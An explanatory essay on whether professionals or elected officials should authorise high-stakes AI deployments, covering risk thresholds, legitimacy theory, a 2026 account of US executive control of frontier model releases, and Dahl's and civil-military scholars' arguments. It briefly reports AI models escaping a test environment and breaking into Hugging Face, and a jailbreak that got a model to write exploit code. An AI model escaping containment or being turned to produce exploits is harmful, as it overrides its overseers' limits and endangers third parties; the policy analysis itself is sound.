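# Who should authorise high-stakes AI deployments: professionals or elected officials

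## What has to be authorised, and who could do it

Authorisation, or sign-off, is a decision to allow an AI system to be released or used, made by someone with the power to refuse. Most software needs only its maker's approval. The question of who else should decide arises when a system could seriously harm people who had no say in its release or use. Democracies have long argued over similar questions, such as who commands the army, who sets interest rates and who tells the police whom to arrest.

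A company that has trained a model able to find unknown flaws in software has to decide whether to sell access, to whom, and with what safeguards. Defenders could use the model to repair their systems, and attackers could use it to break into them. Such a model is likely to be a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. A *capability release* makes a new model, or a new ability of a model, available outside its developer. Developers used to decide on releases by themselves, but by July 2026 the US administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

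Another example is live facial recognition in London. The Metropolitan Police plan to mount cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Software will compare passers-by against a watchlist, and officers on the ground will deal with matches. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop until Parliament has legislated, so it objects to who made the decision as much as to the cameras.

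### Four acts under one word

"Authorise" covers four separate acts, and nothing requires the same people to perform them all.

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Older industries express this limit as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation limit, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, not the manufacturers. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

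Frontier AI has no such number. Developers mostly work with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely or severe harm would be. Many developers also consider marginal risk, the extra danger over some baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues point out that if each release is allowed to be a little riskier than the last, total risk can rise a long way without any single release looking unacceptable. It is also unsettled who should set the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to determining thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended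 to define them too.

Judging whether a particular system falls within the limit is the most technical of the four acts. Testers measure what the system can do, estimate the chance and severity of harm, and add a margin for what the tests may have missed. Even this requires value judgements, because deaths, financial losses and discrimination share no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise acceptable. A *pre-release review* is a test of a model by a government or third party before it reaches customers.

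Final approval is a separate step from testing because a system can pass its tests and still be a bad idea to deploy at a particular time or place. A nominally voluntary review starts to function as final approval when developers cannot in practice refuse it, which is called *de facto licensing*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applies the term to the White House reviews of 2026. The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published it.

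Final approval can also come at two points, when a developer releases a model and when a customer puts it to use. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues for dividing authority between the two. A developer knows its model best but does not know the customer's contracts, local law or approval process, and if it rules on each use it has what Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang would keep strong controls on dangerous capabilities at the developer level and leave each consequential action to the organisation that is accountable for it. The argument suits a bank or a law firm better than a police force, because a force that relies on a false match may pay damages, but the person arrested suffers most of the harm.

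Last, someone must be able to stop a system already in use. This is harder than refusing it at the start, because people have come to depend on it and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its files. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that outside evaluators of frontier models can warn but not halt anything. They regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Stopping a system also depends on somebody recognising the problem. Engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood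 its significance only after an audit in July.

One party can hold all four. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code for complying with the EU's AI Act, the developer defines the tiers of risk, decides which are acceptable, judges its own model against them with a safety margin, and proceeds only if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer holds it back, restricts it or recalls it. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning, normally by the day the model goes on sale, but the code does not require it to wait for permission. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the main safeguard as the requirement that companies, which choose their own level of acceptable risk, fix it in advance so they cannot loosen it when a launch is near.

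### The candidates

Five kinds of body could plausibly hold one or more of these powers. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though arrangements vary by country and company.

| Candidate | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who can call it to account | Acts it could take on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters | Voters, at the next election | Voters; in many countries, constitutional courts | Setting the limit by statute; banning or suspending a use |
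| Elected executive | Voters choose a president; a parliament sustains a prime minister | Voters; the legislature, by impeachment or a no-confidence vote | Legislature, courts, voters | All four |
| Independent agency | The executive, often with the legislature's consent, for a fixed term | In the classic design, the executive, and only for stated causes such as misconduct | Legislature, through hearings and reports; courts | All four, within its mandate |
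| Professional service (police, armed forces) | Government appoints the head; the service recruits the rest | Government or an oversight body | Courts, inspectors, ministers | Judging, the final yes and the stop, for its own use |
| Developer | Shareholders usually elect the board; the board hires the chief executive | Shareholders and the board | Shareholders, customers, regulators, courts | All four, for its own models |

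The second row obscures the fact that voters elect a president but not the people around the president who handle a question like this one. The US president nominates cabinet secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Most White House staff, including the national security adviser, need no Senate vote, and the president can dismiss them at will. British ministers normally sit in Parliament, but those in the House of Lords have no constituents. So "elected officials should decide" often means that an elected official's appointee should decide. Such an appointee differs from the head of an independent agency, whom politicians also appoint, in how quickly the elected official can remove them.

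As Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, German constitutional law allows only officials whose appointment had the consent of a government that Parliament put in office to exercise public power, and any interference with freedom or property needs a statute behind it. Private bodies can exercise delegated powers as an exception, which needs explicit justification, such as their superior expertise. A police chief meets the appointment requirement through a minister. A developer has no such link to Parliament and would have to rely on the exception. Its defenders can reply that a company selling a product exercises no public power. The strength of that reply largely depends on whether releasing a dangerous capability is more like selling a product or making a rule for everyone.

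### Degrees of independence

Most of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from policing and central banking. *Operational independence* is the freedom of a professional body to take particular decisions without direction from politicians. For example, detectives choose whom to arrest, and a minister may not order the arrest of a rival. *Operational responsibility* gives professionals the same decisions but adds a duty to account for them. A police chief who orders a raid must explain it afterwards, and an outside body can investigate it.

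Economists draw a different distinction, between *goal independence*, where a body chooses its own objective, and *instrument independence*, where it chooses only how to reach an objective that others have set. The Bank of England has only instrument independence, since the government sets the inflation target and the Bank sets the interest rate. Debelle and Fischer (1994) defend that arrangement in *How independent should a central bank be?* Steadier inflation means less steady output, and they argue that a central bank should not make this trade-off for society. In their view, a central bank with a clear goal and free choice of means can be held accountable for the result. A similar AI regulator would design its own tests, but someone else would set the acceptable level of risk.

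A *mandate* is the objective and limits that a legislature gives to a body it empowers. For example, the US Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. A Federal Reserve (2024) speech compared mandates to the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, because they keep a bank to its long-term goals despite short-term temptations. An *override* is a legal power of elected officials to reverse or direct an independent body in a stated case. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* mentions a 1992 model by the political economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government may overrule the central banker but incurs a loss when it does. The banker in that model responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones.

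*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence, as when a parliamentary committee questions an agency head and can then cut the agency's powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that a signed record of who approved a decision gives only "answerability" if no consequence can follow. *Capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people after the regulator let Boeing carry out safety checks on its own plane. Delegating those checks shows that the regulator depended on Boeing, which does not prove capture, though capture often starts with such dependence. Most public bodies would depend on AI developers in a similar way, because few can test a frontier model without its developer's help.

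### Legitimacy from participation and from results

*Democratic legitimacy* is the right to take decisions that bind others, derived from the consent and control of citizens. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) divides the arguments for it into two kinds, starting from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. "By the people" gives *input legitimacy*: citizens owe obedience because the decision grew out of their own expressed preferences. "For the people" gives *output legitimacy*: they owe it because the decision serves their common interest and deals with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Courts, constitutional rights and other checks also belong to output legitimacy, because they stop a majority from using its power against a minority.

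Input and output legitimacy can conflict. A decision that everyone affected has agreed to has the strongest possible input legitimacy, but when people's preferences differ, the search for agreement may block any effective solution. Majority rule gets more done, but input legitimacy alone obliges the losers to accept the result only if the majority takes their welfare into account. In the case of the vulnerability-finding model, a small expert panel might reach a sound decision in a week without any citizen having chosen its members, while a parliament might take a year and reach a compromise that helps nobody.

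Scharpf also points out that when the Bundesbank set German interest rates, it could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised the choice. A White House decision on a frontier model used worldwide has the same defect, however democratic it may be inside the United States.

Democracies already accept a good deal of output legitimacy. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's point that all advanced democracies delegate central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. In a later essay, Scharpf went further and gave output legitimacy priority, arguing that solving such problems is what justifies having rulers at all. He also connected the distinction between input and output legitimacy to an older one between governments as agents of the people, who do what citizens ask, and as trustees, who do what is good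 for them.

Engel describes a laboratory experiment that bears on whether citizens care about input or output. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it as tax, which went to charities on a list of ten. By default, a lottery picked the charity. Participants could pay to switch to a system in which their votes counted, and the more personal influence a system gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for charities they liked. Engel concludes that they wanted input as a means to output. The inference is reasonable, but it has limited bearing on the choice between professionals and elected officials, because the alternative to voting was a lottery and participants could not choose to leave the decision to an expert.

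### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether the decision is technical. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, sets out the case for experts: evidence, not voting, settles scientific questions, public debate about AI swings between panic and hype, and the technology moves faster than legislatures. Ter-Minassian's example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, where epidemiology took precedence over public opinion. The example supports the case poorly, because in most countries scientists judged the danger but ministers gave the order. On the other side, Ter-Minassian argues that many governance decisions depend on effects on privacy or work, which lay people can weigh and experts left to themselves overlook.

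Even if the decision is largely technical, insulating experts from politicians does not necessarily produce better decisions, because it also protects bad judgement and may leave the industry as the main outside influence on its regulator. The political theorist Robert Dahl used the word *guardianship* for rule by those thought best qualified rather than by citizens, and anyone proposing an independent AI authority has to explain how it differs from guardianship.

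One reply is to divide the work so that a legislature sets the limit on risk, specialists judge systems against it, and an elected official can override their decision. That leaves disputes about how to divide the work and whether a legal limit can mean much when nobody can yet quantify the risk. Any arrangement also depends on public acceptance, since even a well-designed authority may not survive its first serious mistake if citizens regard it as illegitimate, while they may tolerate a crude one for years if they trust whoever runs it.

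## How the White House came to control frontier model releases in 2026

The United States acquired a crude authority of this kind in 2026 without a vote in Congress. The change began with a product announcement.

In April Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale and offered it to organisations it had chosen, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

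The government could already examine some models before release through agreements between several developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the results.

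### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the first attempt at a more formal process. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order on 21 May. The leaked draft would have let developers volunteer their most capable models for government inspection during a 90-day window before release. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying in.

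David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on a fear within the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing and erase American companies' lead over China. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. But days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's own movement had asked for mandatory testing, and a faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed.

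Frazier and Rozenshtein thought opponents of regulation had undermined their own cause. They expected that officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case, and that a White House facing a serious AI-enabled attack would have to improvise. They conceded that the draft's ninety days was a long time, since developers had recently released six models in three months by one count they cite, and that CAISI might not have the staff to review them all.

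Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The window was now 30 days. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the industry's objections had some effect.

### Who does what under the order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is almost entirely about cybersecurity. It centres on "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cybersecurity ability passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the defence department's codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, sets this threshold using classified benchmarks. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

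The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, again after consulting others. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before the partners get access, the public might not get a model until well over a month after officials first see it.

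The order formally gives only a consulting role to the National Cyber Director, who runs a White House office, and to the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. It does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI had been doing the testing. The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw no clear reason to give the Treasury that job and suspected that it reflected Bessent's influence over AI policy since Mythos.

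One clause of the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models shall "be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what agencies can do under that section. Another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and a third denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

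The order provides for judging a system, but not for the other three acts that make up authorisation. The NSA's threshold determines which models officials examine, but nobody has to set an acceptable level of risk. The order gives nobody the final say on a release or the power to stop a model in use. The Congressional Research Service also saw a gap in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

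### The export controls of June

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department found a power to stop a model in a different law.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing members. The government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, suspending access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

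Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers reach these models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access.

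The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and in one case write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, taking Fable offline denied attackers very little. But the account comes from the company whose product was at stake. Outsiders had little to check it against, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights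 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. Businesses that had built Fable into their products lost service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that these businesses might in future have to check the nationality of anyone whose requests reached a controlled model, even through an automated tool.

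On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties put twelve questions to Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the notice process the statute requires before naming an emerging technology, and whether it had held rival models to the same standard. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

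The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June, the deadline the members had set for a reply, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls and wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Enterprise AI World).

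By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had treated as grounds for a shutdown.

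### GPT-5.6 and the customer lists

While Fable was still offline, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The June order gave both offices only a right to be consulted.

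Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 organisations, the figure given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

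OpenAI then negotiated with two cabinet members, Lutnick and Bessent, in what Altman described as a "collaborative back and forth". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made many changes during the talks. On 7 July the administration gave what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called a green light, and the public launch came on 9 July. The restriction had lasted 13 days.

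The government's role soon extended beyond single launches. Constantin recounts that by 17 July, when CNBC reported the change, both Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", in effect denying that it approves anything, although Lutnick had used the word "approve" less than three weeks earlier.

### The unpublished framework

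The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. On 4 August, officials previewed the framework for executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance, while others said this was natural for a document that would change with the technology.

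Defenders of the secrecy give that as one reason and national security as another. National security is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a hostile developer could train a model to hide what the tests look for, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who shares the industry's worry about licensing, accepted that officials might have to classify the benchmark but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

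Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Officials told the August meeting that they might include open-weight models later. The exemption is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall these models once people have downloaded them. It also affects competition. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, so most of the companies that knew the rules were big ones.

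On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued the National Cyber Director's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department in federal court in Washington to get the document. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the suit enforces an August Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. Because the suit is about records, a victory would reveal the rules but not strike them down. The group asked for a preliminary injunction on the day it sued, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December. In mid-October Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

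### The NSA and cryptography in December

The dispute moved from releases to research on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

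*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government had wanted more than that. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The June order does not provide for requests to stop research.

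The companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

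VandeHei added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He named neither the models nor a source. If this is accurate, the government was already refusing some releases, whatever it called the process.

### Voluntary review or licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the most complete argument that this amounts to licensing. It argues that the administration's steps together let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, even though no single step created a licensing regime. The arrangement depends on the threat of export controls. Bove, citing Politico, writes that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw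 Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. The Commerce Department then forced the model offline, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a limited launch. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, and few investors would ignore the chance of the government switching off its main product.

The administration can answer that critics have conflated the review with the export controls. The review is voluntary under the order, and OpenAI called its own participation voluntary. The export controls came from an existing statute, applied to two versions of one model because of a specific concern, and lasted 18 days.

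The administration can also argue that the danger was real, and much of its evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about five days. The incident is strong evidence of risk, but it gives weaker support for checking models before release, because the damage happened during OpenAI's own testing, before such a check would have taken place.

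The label "de facto licensing" fits the summer of 2026 fairly well. The developer that resisted a request lost its best product for more than two weeks, and the next one complied. But two companies are a small sample, and Anthropic's quarrel with the administration had other causes, including the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge found the blacklisting to be "unlawful retaliation". The phrase "without a statute" needs qualifying because the Commerce Department did invoke an export control statute, though no law establishes the review itself.

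Neither Anthropic nor the Center for American Progress, a think tank, objects to the government having the power to block deployments. In its June statement, Anthropic supported blocking unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject.

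### How far one administration's conduct is evidence

The June shutdown shows that an elected government can stop a widely used frontier model within hours. The government could do this because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, which is not the case with open-weight models.

The year is much weaker evidence about elected control in general. Congress only sent letters. Trump cancelled one order and signed another, but his appointees made most of the known decisions between and after those two actions. The year therefore tested an elected executive acting alone under rules that voters could not read, which is only one way elected officials could hold this power, and probably the least accountable. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It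 distrusts this administration because of its record of punishing opponents. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns one president's character and is not an argument against elected officials in general.

The think tank's better argument is about discretion. Under secret rules, it points out, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, and the think tank has no evidence that anything like it has happened. But outsiders couldn't tell if it did, and the same would be true if an independent agency applied secret rules. The NSA is staffed by professional specialists, and its part of the process is the most secret.

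Sacks's telephone call is more awkward for defenders of elected control, because one well-connected person changed national policy in a morning. That would have been harder if the decision had belonged to a board with fixed terms and a duty to publish its reasons. But Bannon's allies and Bessent had access to the same president, and the order came back within a fortnight. The politics of May and June don't show whether 30 days is a better window than 90. Judging whether the reviews made anyone safer would require the test results and a list of the models that officials refused or changed, and the government has published neither.

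## The case for elected officials: democratic theory and civilian control of the military

The main arguments for giving elected officials the last word on dangerous technology long predate the events of 2026, and many date from the decades when the United States was building its nuclear arsenal. Political theorists debated whether experts should rule, and scholars of the military debated how politicians can control soldiers who know far more about war than they do.

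### Dahl's argument against guardianship

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, took up the theorists' question in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Nuclear weapons are close to the worst case for democratic control because the subject is technical and partly secret, decisions may have to be made quickly, and few voters know much about it. Dahl had already written in a 1953 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic political processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy.

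Dahl takes the case for guardianship seriously. People trust surgeons to operate on them and pilots to fly them because of their expertise. Governing is harder than flying, so perhaps it should also be left to experts. Dahl says the guardians would need moral knowledge of what the public good is, technical knowledge of how to reach it, and "virtue", by which he means the ability and the will to pursue it.

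Dahl replies that a patient chooses the surgeon, can refuse the operation and can get a second opinion elsewhere. The patient has delegated a decision and can take it back, whereas the subjects of a guardian have given it up permanently, which Dahl calls alienating it. So although nearly everyone trusts experts, that trust does not amount to consent to be ruled by them.

He then separates technical knowledge from the choice of ends. A physicist can work out what a warhead would do to a city, but cannot determine from that calculation whether a government may threaten to destroy a city to prevent a war. Perhaps no one has expert knowledge of such questions. If some people do, they did not get it from a career in missile guidance.

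Risk is a harder case because experts seem able to calculate it. Suppose one policy will certainly kill 10,000 people, while another has a 99 per cent chance of killing no one and a 1 per cent chance of killing 900,000, an average of 9,000 deaths. Two specialists can agree on these figures and still prefer different policies because one is more averse to catastrophe. Neither has a technical reason to impose their own attitude to risk on the people who would die. In nuclear strategy, the figures are also largely guesses, since nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable involves the same kind of judgement.

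Dahl's guardians would also struggle to have enough expertise. Nuclear policy draws on physics, engineering, intelligence about foreign governments, economics and ethics, and an expert in one of these fields is a layperson in the others. Someone has to weigh what the specialists report, and no field of expertise covers that task.

On the question of virtue, Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, attributes two further arguments to Dahl. The first is that an elite that knew the moral truth might still not act on it without popular control, and the second is that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects both, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and that this casts doubt on the moral case for universal suffrage. The premise is hard to deny, but guardianship also requires a method of identifying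 the better-qualified people that everyone else accepts and that the guardians cannot later rig, and no country has found one.

Dahl concedes that most citizens cannot judge nuclear strategy. He thought that the United States, despite its elections, already had a form of guardianship in this field, because a small group of officials and advisers had made the main decisions with little public debate. His remedy was to make citizens more competent, and in a later book he proposed panels of about a thousand people chosen by lot.

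These concessions limit how far Dahl's argument supports elected officials. He defends control by citizens, and a president who relies on the same secret briefings as everyone else in the room provides only part of that. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes a writer named Benedict, who draws on Dahl to complain that citizens leave policy "to the elected and to the experts". Still, politicians differ from guardians in that voters can remove them and even the losers accept the method by which they took office.

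### Three accounts of control over soldiers

Dahl offers less guidance on how politicians can exercise final authority over specialists who know more than they do. Scholars of civil-military relations have studied this problem since the 1950s.

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote *The Soldier and the State* (1957) when a large standing army in peacetime was still new to Americans. He regarded officers as professionals, like doctors, whose skill was the management of violence. One way to control them is to fill the officer corps with people who share the politics of whoever is in power. Huntington called this *subjective control* and disliked it because in practice it gives one party or class its own army. Under *objective control*, which he preferred, politicians decide whether and why to fight, officers run a separate professional sphere, and the army stays out of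 politics in return. He even argued that professional standards could justify an officer in disobeying a politician's order if it was militarily absurd and had no political implications.

On Huntington's account, the president and Congress would decide whether the country should have machines that choose their own targets, and officers would decide whether a particular drone was fit for battle. These decisions are hard to separate, because judging whether a drone is reliable enough includes setting how often it may mistake a tractor for a tank, and therefore how many civilian deaths the government will accept.

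In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, abandoned the idea of a separate military sphere. He borrowed the *principal-agent model* from economics, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job than the principal. Here civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Officers can "work", which means doing what civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk". Even a hard-working general shirks if he inflates the estimated cost of an operation he dislikes.

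Civilians choose how closely to watch officers, and watching takes time and strains goodwill. Put simply, an officer shirks when the gain from getting their own way is greater than the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The model therefore predicts shirking when the two sides want very different things, or when civilians rarely check and rarely punish.

Feaver also claims that civilians have a "right to be wrong", a point about authority that the model alone does not establish. Officers can estimate how likely an operation is to fail and how many people would die. Civilians should judge whether that risk is worth running, because they answer to the public that bears it. An officer who thinks a lawful decision is foolish should say so and then carry it out.

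On this view, an elected official could approve an AI weapon that the generals distrust, or refuse one that they want, without first proving them wrong. Feaver's model also explains why this power may be less useful than it seems. The official relies on information passed up through a chain of agents, all of whom would rather report good news. The service that wants the weapon usually runs the tests, and the manufacturer knows more about the software than the service does.

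Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy at Johns Hopkins, proposed that civilian leaders control the military through an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but only the civilian decides. His *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, none of whom left military matters to the military. They seldom dictated operations, but they kept asking questions until the answers made sense, and they replaced generals whose answers did not. Ben-Gurion, who expected a war, spent months of 1947 closely questioning the commanders of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, about their weapons, training and organisation.

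Cohen's politician would personally approve the drone, after reading about its failures on the test range and asking why nobody had tested it in a town. The book's weakness as evidence is that all four leaders won. The usual counterexample is Lyndon Johnson, who chose bombing targets in Vietnam. Cohen answers that Johnson fussed over details but never made his generals defend their strategy. Even so, a procedure has to work under ordinary politicians as well. Feaver's account is more useful for designing one, because it assumes no special talent in the person at the top and focuses on who controls the information.

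### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

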